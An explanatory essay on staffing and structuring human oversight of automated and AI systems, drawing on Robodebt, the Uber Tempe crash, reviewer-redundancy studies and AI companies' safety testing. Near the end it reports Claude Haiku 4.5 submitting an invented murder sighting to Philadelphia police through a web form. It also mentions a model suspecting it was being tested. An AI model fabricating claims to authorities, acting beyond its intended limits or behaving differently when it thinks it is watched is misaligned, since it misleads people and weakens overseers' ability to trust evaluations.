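Writing the roles down can reveal gaps. Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for an AI that uses recorded video interviews to score job applicants from 0 to 100. The system transcribes what each applicant says and rates the transcript. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and those applicants may then get lower scores than they deserve.

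In this example, a hiring manager decides whether to use the score for each applicant. A technician watches error rates and fairness measures across all applicants, and a compliance officer assesses whether reported problems amount to unfairness. When the researchers documented the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk of "diffusion of responsibility," in which each of two officially designated overseers might rely on the other to act.

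For example, the manager might hear a crackling recording from an applicant with a strong accent but assume that the technician's dashboard would have raised an alarm if accents were a problem. The technician might see normal averages and assume that managers are discarding the bad recordings. Both are doing their own jobs reasonably well, but the applicant still gets an unfair score. Adding a second person to a check doesn't remove this risk and may create it.

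The completed hiring template doesn't fully solve the problem either. It tells all the overseers to intervene according to their training, duties and "own discretion", but sets no error rate at which the manager must ignore a score or the technician must switch the system off. A rule such as "above one wrong word in ten, the manager watches the interview and disregards the score" would give each much less reason to wait for the other to act. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the employer would have to test it.

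Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight in air traffic control may fail because the division of responsibility between controllers and supervisors is unclear, or because controllers have too much to do. Controllers are responsible for their own sector of airspace and its boundary with the next one. Supervisors look for conflicts across sectors and spread the traffic evenly. If the software misjudges two aircraft converging near a boundary, two controllers and a supervisor could all be responsible for the problem.

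Aviation deals with this partly by giving frontline staff the authority to act. In the template, controllers and supervisors can immediately override a recommendation, disable a malfunctioning tool, move work to someone else or call in technical staff. A controller who suspects a false collision warning can keep the aircraft apart without first settling who is responsible for the software. Somebody still has to report the fault afterwards, and overlapping responsibilities can do harm at that stage because each person may think another has already reported it. One workable rule is that the person who overrides the software files the report, even if someone else saw the problem first.

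### When a reviewer also has an output target

Gaube and colleagues identify productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as one factor that undermines oversight. In their hiring example, the manager who is supposed to question the AI's scores also answers to a group leader for finishing the hiring quickly.

A reviewer at the agency with 4.8 hours for casework can check 48 cases a day at six minutes each. If a manager sets a target of 60, the time per case falls to 4.8 minutes. In the agency's trial, reviewers caught 94% of seeded errors at six minutes per case and 78% at four and a half. The target discourages rejections most, because each one takes an extra seven and a half minutes to record, which could be spent on another case. A reviewer who is one case short late in the day therefore has an incentive to accept the next recommendation.

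Organizations can separate the roles so that the people who oversee the AI have no stake in output. In the air traffic template, Gaube and colleagues call for clearly separating compliance staff from operational staff. A compliance officer whose bonus doesn't depend on output can suspend the AI during a busy period without losing pay.

Separating oversight from operational work works less well for checks on individual cases. Air traffic controllers oversee the software while directing aircraft, and accepting or overriding its suggestions is part of that work. Someone who only watched the software would know less about the traffic and have a duller job. Separate oversight also requires more staff, and someone who no longer handles applications may gradually lose the skill to judge them.

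The agency could therefore keep its reviewers responsible for the check but no longer hold them to the target. The shift lead would answer for the queue, and managers would judge reviewers by how many seeded errors they catch and how many correct recommendations they reject. The shift lead would then face the conflict between speed and accuracy but, unlike a reviewer, can respond to a long queue by asking for more staff or holding back new cases. The compliance officer, who should report to someone outside operations, can step in if the shift lead gives in to pressure to clear the queue.

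### What a better screen could not fix

People who have done a job themselves may keep doing it when they are supposed to be overseeing a machine. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with four groups of three people, all experienced at grading student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. Afterwards they called this inefficient, and some felt frustrated or useless. One participant knew that the task was oversight but "reverted to old habits of grading exams".

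Participants who graded every answer hadn't necessarily misunderstood the task. The researchers had told them that university rules required a person to check whether the AI had awarded points correctly, and grading every answer is a natural way to do that. The instructions didn't say how many answers to check or which errors mattered most. With time to reflect, participants proposed more selective approaches, such as looking at students who had narrowly failed, or at answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to be weakest.

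They then designed screens on paper to make the role clearer. Two of the groups left out the choice to accept or reject each test, because it tempted people to regrade everything, and one of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them. Leaving out that choice could suit the agency's engineer, who looks for patterns over many cases, but it would be wrong for reviewers, because the agency issues no decision until one of them has acted on the case. Nobody tested the paper designs, and a single exercise with twelve people can't show how overseers behave after a month in the job.

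Faas and colleagues' three-month study of eight tutors, mentioned earlier, is better evidence on that point. Each week, every tutor reviewed at least five of the AI assistant's conversations with students. After two months the researchers made six changes, most of them new features on the tutors' screen. The most popular were a filter for choosing which conversations to review, which made the work less monotonous, and a page for sharing interesting cases, which gave tutors a sense of community. All but one tutor also rated their mastery of the task higher afterwards, though they had only about three weeks with the new version.

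Even after the changes, the tutors didn't know what they were supposed to enforce, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, for example how much of an answer a hint should give away. One tutor complained that tutors "really don't know what exactly is the goal". Another noticed that they had treated something as a fault in one conversation and as the opposite in the next. Faas and colleagues argue that better design can't solve this. A screen can display a standard and show where tutors disagree about it, but the teaching team, or whoever else runs the system, has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. If they don't, whichever tutor opens a conversation has to choose the standard for it.

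The same thing would happen at the agency if one reviewer accepted a three-month-old payslip and another rejected it. The duty table therefore needs one more line, for a person who decides what counts as an error and answers reviewers' questions within a day. The agency also can't measure detection until that person has defined an error, because it can't count the errors reviewers miss.

### Blame without control

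Some participants in the grading workshops felt personally answerable for the AI's mistakes, and some would have finished the checking in their free time. Organisations can exploit that feeling. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. She called this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

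One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the control-room operators. They did make mistakes, but a light on their panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed. Citing Elish, Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility can shift from designers and organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats.

Her argument applies to duty tables, because a manager can use one to assign blame in advance. Suppose the agency wrote that each reviewer "is responsible for the accuracy of the decision" and then allowed 2.4 minutes per case. The table would be clear, but reviewers would take the blame for errors that the agency's own staffing made likely. So for every duty, the agency should check whether the owner has the time, information and power to carry it out. If not, the duty belongs to whoever controls those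 things, in this case the manager who set the staffing level.

The agency can still hold a reviewer to account for accepting a recommendation without opening the payslip, provided it had allowed enough time to open it. If reviewers could always blame the system, careless ones would escape criticism and everyone would have less reason to concentrate. Elish's argument doesn't excuse negligence, but it does mean that an investigator should look at the working conditions before deciding that a reviewer was negligent.

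### Robodebt

Clear duties for front-line staff don't help when a scheme's design is faulty and the people who know this don't stop the scheme. This happened in Australia between 2015 and 2019, in a programme that became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, used fairly simple software rather than AI to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

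The software compared people's yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported to the department each fortnight. Where it lacked fortnightly figures, it could spread the year's income evenly, a method called income averaging. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they truthfully reported nothing, and so produces a debt they don't owe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful.

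Staff had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt moved that work to the people who had received the benefits. They had to explain the mismatch, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they didn't, the system could calculate a debt from the average without an official examining the evidence. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each.

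Some officials had reason to doubt the scheme before it began, according to an account of the Commission's report in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. In June 2014 an internal paper at Human Services set out the idea without identifying the law as an obstacle. A second department, Social Services, learned of the plan in October and sought its own legal advice, which said in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time, and the scheme started about eight months later.

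Warnings continued after the launch. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several oversight agencies held inquiries and that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases. These rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept using averaging for everyone else until November 2019.

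Part of the explanation is that one department held the legal advice while another built the scheme, and nothing required them to work together. Officials at Human Services had made clear they would develop the proposal alone. The departments' duties seem to have been unclear, and a rule that legal warnings must reach whoever runs a programme might have helped.

But the Commission's findings point more strongly to role conflict and, worse, to deliberate concealment. Holmes's preface, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a rushed launch, little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and officials who went to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings. It also describes "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the missing legal basis from coming to light. These officials had a duty to obey the law but a strong incentive to deliver the savings, and they often followed the incentive.

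Even a very senior official met resistance. Renee Leon, a former head of Human Services, told the Commission that the minister, Stuart Robert, at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme, according to the Goulburn Post. Robert replied that he had "worked hard to get the legal advice and close down" the scheme. Both accounts could be true of different stages in 2019, but by then the scheme had been running for about four years.

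A duty table would not have made dishonest officials honest, but it could have made the advice harder to suppress. It could have required Social Services to send any finding of illegality to the heads of both departments within a day, and barred the launch until a lawyer answered the finding in writing. It could also have made one named person responsible for counting lost tribunal cases by reason, so that repeated rulings against averaging led to a decision about the whole scheme. The Commission recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions in government, which would put some of that work outside the control of the department that wants the savings. The agency could apply this idea on a small scale by having its compliance officer send doubts about legality to an outside auditor and the head of the agency at the same time.

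## Whether to add a second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 70% of an AI's errors, a second who is equally good and works independently will catch 70% of the rest, bringing the total to 91%. A third such reviewer would bring it to 97.3%. The example comes from *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024).

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer does as well on the errors the first one missed as on errors in general. Let a be the share of errors the first reviewer catches, and b the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches. Then:

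Share the pair catches = a + (1 − a) × b

If a is 70% and b is only 35%, the pair catches about 80%. The labour still doubles, but the gain is about 10 percentage points instead of 21.

The value of b may be low for two main reasons. Some errors are hard for everyone to catch, so if a payslip is too blurred for one reviewer to read, a colleague probably can't read it either. People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking too.

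An organisation that has more time for review could give it to the first reviewer instead of adding a second. The table uses the invented agency's trial results and assumes that paired reviewers are fully independent and that the AI gets 60 recommendations wrong each day.

| Arrangement | Total minutes per case | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, 3 minutes each | 6 | 82% | 11 |
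| One reviewer, 6 minutes | 6 | 94% | 4 |
| One reviewer, 8 minutes | 8 | 95% | 3 |
| Two reviewers, 4.5 minutes each | 9 | 95% | 3 |
| Two reviewers, 6 minutes each | 12 | 99.6% | Fewer than 1 |

Two hurried reviewers do worse than one who has enough time, so the agency should first give each reviewer the full six minutes. After that, more time for the same reviewer achieves little, and a second reviewer could add more. But reviewing every case twice would take 30 more employees and another 120 hours a day to catch three or four more errors each day. That is about 35 hours per error, and more if the remaining errors are hard for everyone to spot.

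A second reviewer also adds mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the 1,140 correct recommendations, and either can reject a case alone, wrong rejections rise from about 23 a day to 45. The agency can avoid most of these by sending disagreements to a third person, which takes more time.

### How sharing a check changes people's effort

Aircraft with advanced automation carry two pilots partly so that someone notices when the autopilot fails. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether two people are better at this than one. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automation hadn't flagged. They were also as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation when other information contradicted it. Training about automation bias made people follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed as many unflagged problems. A related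 experiment with professional pilots found no advantage for crews either.

The researchers suspected that crew members had relied on each other, but they hadn't measured how much each person checked. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured this in two experiments. People handled several tasks at once, including monitoring an automated process and cross-checking its decisions. Some monitored alone and others shared the monitoring with a partner. Of those with partners, one group expected only the team to be evaluated, while another expected individual feedback.

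In Cymek's study, people who expected only a team evaluation made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, partners found no more failures than one person working alone. People who expected individual feedback checked about as much as solo workers, and their teams found more failures than one person working alone.

Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. It is strongest when nobody can tell who did what, when a partner performs well, and when both people do the same work, so that each person's effort seems unnecessary. A modest drop by each person can mean that the pair misses many more errors. If two reviewers would each catch 70% of errors alone but only 52.5% when paired, a drop of a quarter, together they catch 77% instead of 91%, even if their misses are independent.

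A machine can have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected first, with defects marked in red, though the researchers had placed the marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked.

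People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about the same area of it, and said they had tried equally hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. The study was small and didn't measure attention directly. But if the explanation is right, a manager can't detect the problem from review times or from whether a reviewer opened the right document, and needs to use seeded errors instead.

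Much like the students with the robot, the agency's reviewers check work that a usually reliable machine has already done. Adding a second reviewer gives each of them another reason to be less careful, since a colleague is also checking the work.

### Keeping the two judgments independent

Pairs do better when each person checks separately. In her 2024 study, Cymek asked people to search blurred images resembling mammograms for the letter E among similar letters. One image in ten contained an E. Some people worked alone, and others believed they were making the first or second inspection in a team. In one experiment, the second inspector couldn't see the first inspector's marks. In the other, the second inspector saw accurate marks on the first 240 images and none on the last 80, as if a good partner had become tired.

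| | Targets found alone | Targets found by pairs | False alarms alone | False alarms by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector's marks hidden | 40% | 71% | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| First inspector's marks visible | 36% | 67% | 1.6 | 4.3 |

(The false alarms are averages over all 320 images. The detection rates in the second row cover only the last 80.)

With the marks hidden, pairs found slightly more than the 64% of targets expected from two independent people who each find 40%, and there was no sign of loafing. With the marks visible, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. But the second inspectors didn't find significantly fewer targets than people working alone, and pairs did about as well as those in the experiment with hidden marks.

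Hiding the first opinion made little difference here, but it has mattered more in busier work. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who could see a very reliable partner's results checked much less, while those who couldn't see them kept up their effort. In a 1997 study of document checking, the second person spent less time and missed more errors only if the first had been highly reliable.

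These differences help explain why Cymek's 2018 teams gained nothing from a second person. They were watching the same process at the same time, had other work to do, and expected no individual feedback. Reviewers at the agency would also be busy and would usually have a reliable partner, so the agency has good reason to protect their independence:

- Each reviewer records a decision before seeing the other's.
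- At least one of them decides before seeing the AI's recommendation, because otherwise the same wrong recommendation can mislead both.
- The software hides who made the other review. Interviews with hospital staff about double-checking medicine doses suggest that people defer to senior colleagues and neglect the second check when they are short of time.
- The agency reports seeded errors caught by each person, not only by the pair.

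Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots feel accountable for their performance in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. The pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Individual feedback has better support, although it still needs a test with professionals over several months.

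Evidence from real work also suggests that independent review helps, but only slightly. In Dutch breast screening, radiologists who didn't know their colleague's opinion found marginally more cancers as a pair than those who did, but also raised slightly more false alarms.

### One radiologist instead of two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

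In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to reveal the marks only at the end of their own reading. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

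| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 29% more detected cancers, 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. At about a minute per reading, roughly the pace in the English study of radiologists' fatigue, the reduction in readings saves about 800 hours.

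Single reading could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the final results counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93.

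That difference could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, just under the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. AI-supported screening also detected 80.5% of the cancers that came to light, compared with 73.8% for double reading, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Many Swedish regions have started using the method.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the risk scores and how much from the marks. But other research supports using AI in place of a reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI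 found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

MASAI is strong evidence against assuming that two people are always safer than one, but it is weaker evidence about overseeing AI, because the radiologists' job was to find cancer and the software gave them another way to find it. The agency's reviewers have to find the AI's mistakes, so the AI can't serve as the second reviewer. A separate program might be able to, if it fails on different cases than the AI does.

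The agency can still send only the riskiest cases to two people. Suppose it can identify a tenth of its cases, 120 a day, that contain half of the AI's 60 errors. A second six-minute review of those cases takes 12 hours a day, or three more employees. First reviewers miss about two of the 30 errors, and an independent colleague would catch most of those. That is about seven hours of extra review per error caught, compared with 35 if every case got a second review.

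### Two people for biometric identification

The AI Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, usually without their involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

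Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt from the two-person check, but only where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. The exemption can apply in many of the settings where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The Act's preamble says the two people may come from different organisations and that one may be the system's operator. It adds that automatic log entries could be enough to record their checks. The rule applies from 2 December 2027, like the Act's other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems.

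Requiring a second reviewer is sound in principle, because a false match goes ahead only if both people accept it. Suppose each would reject 70% of false matches when working alone. Out of 100 false matches, one person would let 30 through, and two people working independently would let 9 through. If the second person rejected only 35% of the false matches that the first had accepted, about 20 would get through. A second reviewer also increases the number of correct matches rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of them independently, the pair will reject nearly 10%.

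The word "separately" should rule out a joint decision, but the article doesn't explicitly forbid showing the second person the first one's answer. The experiments suggest that organisations should hide that answer, especially where staff are busy and the first person is usually right. Organisations should also consider having each person compare the two faces before seeing the system's confidence score. None of these experiments tested pairs of people checking facial matches, so nobody can yet say how many errors the rule will prevent. An auditor could check the logs for second confirmations that regularly arrive two seconds after the first, which are unlikely to be real checks.

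### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. One operator sat behind the wheel, but until the previous autumn Uber had put two people in each car.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, describes how Uber went from two operators per car to one. The person in the driver's seat used to watch the road, ready to take over, while a colleague in the passenger seat followed the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that made note-taking simpler. The change also let it run more cars.

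The remaining operator had to:

- monitor the road and the driving system;
- keep both hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake;
- notice unusual events and record them on the tablet;
- take over in an emergency.

The operator had to look away from the road at least occasionally to record events on the tablet. Uber's design of the car also made the emergency duty unusually demanding. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent but held back emergency braking, leaving the operator to act. Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that the car's manufacturer, Volvo, had built in.

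The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointed at each operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so after a report of a possible violation. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving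 mode and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

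That statement of cause doesn't include the move to one operator. In its separate findings, the NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a layer of safety, which made the lack of supervision more harmful. It didn't conclude that a second operator would have prevented the death. The extra duty doesn't explain the distraction, because the tablet's records show that the operator wasn't using the tablet just before the crash.

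A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen the pedestrian, but would have been working on a laptop for part of the time. The NTSB also describes the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. Losing that reminder may have mattered more, since it is hard to watch a television show for most of a trip beside a colleague who is supposed to report it. In Cymek's experiments, by contrast, partners couldn't see each other work. A second person can therefore help by being able to see when the first neglects the task, even if they spot few additional hazards.

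When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and relieved the driver of note-taking. It also installed cameras that alerted drivers and sent a report to a supervisor whenever they looked away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the cameras together began to address the failures of oversight. Uber introduced both at once and limited the tests to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop, so its later safety record can't show how much the second person contributed.

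## How AI companies staff safety testing and monitoring

AI companies test a model before release to find out what it can do and whether it misbehaves. Afterwards they monitor it in use, including within the company. Like the invented agency's work, this requires enough time for each model, enough people and computing power for the volume of work, and someone with the duty and authority to act. Much of the evidence about this work comes from the companies or from unnamed employees, so outsiders can check little of it.

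### Less time to test each model

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the newspaper's account, which drew on eight people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A team with one week would probably have missed them.

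OpenAI answered that automated tests had sped up its evaluations. This is partly convincing, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair, because OpenAI spent part of those six months making the model safer. But automation helps less when an expert has to invent a new test after seeing something odd, or when a laboratory trial with volunteers takes weeks to run. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that people involved in testing o3, one of the models in question, complained of too few resources and less thorough tests.

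METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported similar limits as an outside tester of o3. It wrote in April 2025 that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Hurried tests like this tend to understate what a model can do, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

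Testers can need more time than they have, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to the model's system card (the report a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks), Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, first got access on 24 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no glaring misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo judged that it would need substantial further experiments to learn more, and declined to give a formal assessment.

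| Model | Testers | Time | Limits the testers described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI's testers | Six months | Some dangerous capabilities appeared only after two months |
| o3 (2025) | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days, for some of them | Less thorough tests, too few resources |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Apollo Research | 12 days from first access to release | Too little evidence for a formal assessment |

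These periods are only roughly comparable, because they don't show how many people worked on each test or for how many hours. The accounts also give only the time available, not the time needed, so a reader can't calculate the shortfall the way the agency can with its six minutes per case. A company could provide the missing figure by asking each outside tester, before setting a release date, how long a proper test would take, and then publishing the answer alongside the time it gave.

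The company that sets the testing period also wants to release the model, and an outside tester usually can't postpone the launch. Apollo used its only power and withheld its opinion, so its name didn't serve as automatic approval. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the refusal, but it still released the model on schedule.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

Safety researchers need computing power as well as staff, because most of their experiments involve running or training large models. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" and set a goal of solving the problem within four years.

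The team lasted less than a year. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become a lower priority than "shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team's share of computing power had never approached 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors.

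The sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint supports them. The wording of the promise was also open to dispute. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and 1,000 units two years later, 20 units would be a fifth of the first amount but only 2% of the second. OpenAI didn't specify how much the team would get each year or who would settle a disagreement, and it published no figures that would have let outsiders track delivery. A usable promise would have included an amount for each quarter and a named person outside the product teams who could release it.

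Windows Central treated the 2025 report on shortened testing as confirmation of Leike's complaint. Both suggest that safety work lacked resources, but they concern different kinds of work. Superalignment was long-term research, and a company could give it too few processors while still testing each new model carefully.

Companies still disclose little that would show whether their safety teams are large enough. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives one staffing figure, the roughly 150 product engineers the company temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic also moved some researchers to safeguards and security, paused most new product features, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

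The surge was a serious commitment of people, and more concrete than a percentage of computing power. But it was temporary, so it doesn't show how many people do the work in an ordinary month, and the post gives no number for those who review transcripts or flagged tasks. Anthropic also writes that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those that outside companies ran for it, and another 50 engineers with the same assignment would presumably have missed them too.

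### Who answers for safety inside the company

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers who should do this work. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable models, which differ from the duties on deployers described earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused to sign.

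That chapter asks companies to assign four responsibilities for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model:

| Responsibility | Work involved | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
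| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk work and checking how it is going | An executive who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the work is adequate | Internal auditors, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The third row is the most useful because it separates the person who monitors the risk from the people who want to launch the model. The agency does the same when its compliance officer reports to someone outside operations. The code also calls for a company's management to oversee the resources these people get, including staff, money, information and computing power. Under such a rule, OpenAI's board would have had a reason to ask what had happened to the 20%. But the code sets no amounts, so a company can still fill all four posts and give the people in them too few resources.

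Companies' own frameworks name similar roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, and in 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Someone in his position has enough standing to be heard, but also helps run the research that creates the risk. Under the code, such a person could own the risk but couldn't independently monitor it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it, so the group's advice can be rejected even when its work is excellent.

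Commitments in the United States are newer and looser. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026 that Trump called "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

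The companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are final. This could work if the contracts let auditors widen their inspections once the standards arrive. Otherwise, an auditor may have agreed to examine too little. The standards could also require figures missing from the companies' reports, such as how many people review flagged behaviour, how many flags arrive, and how long each flag takes to be reviewed.

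### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The sighting was false, and the page contained no description of the killer.

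Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. A list of prohibited actions covers only what its author thought of, so a list of permitted actions would have been safer here.

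The tip did little harm because the police system marked it as spam and detectives never received it. The police haven't explained why. Anthropic had no part in that, and a more convincing message might have reached an investigator.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police (8 October by its own account) | 81 |
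| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the main question is why nobody noticed it for 72 days.

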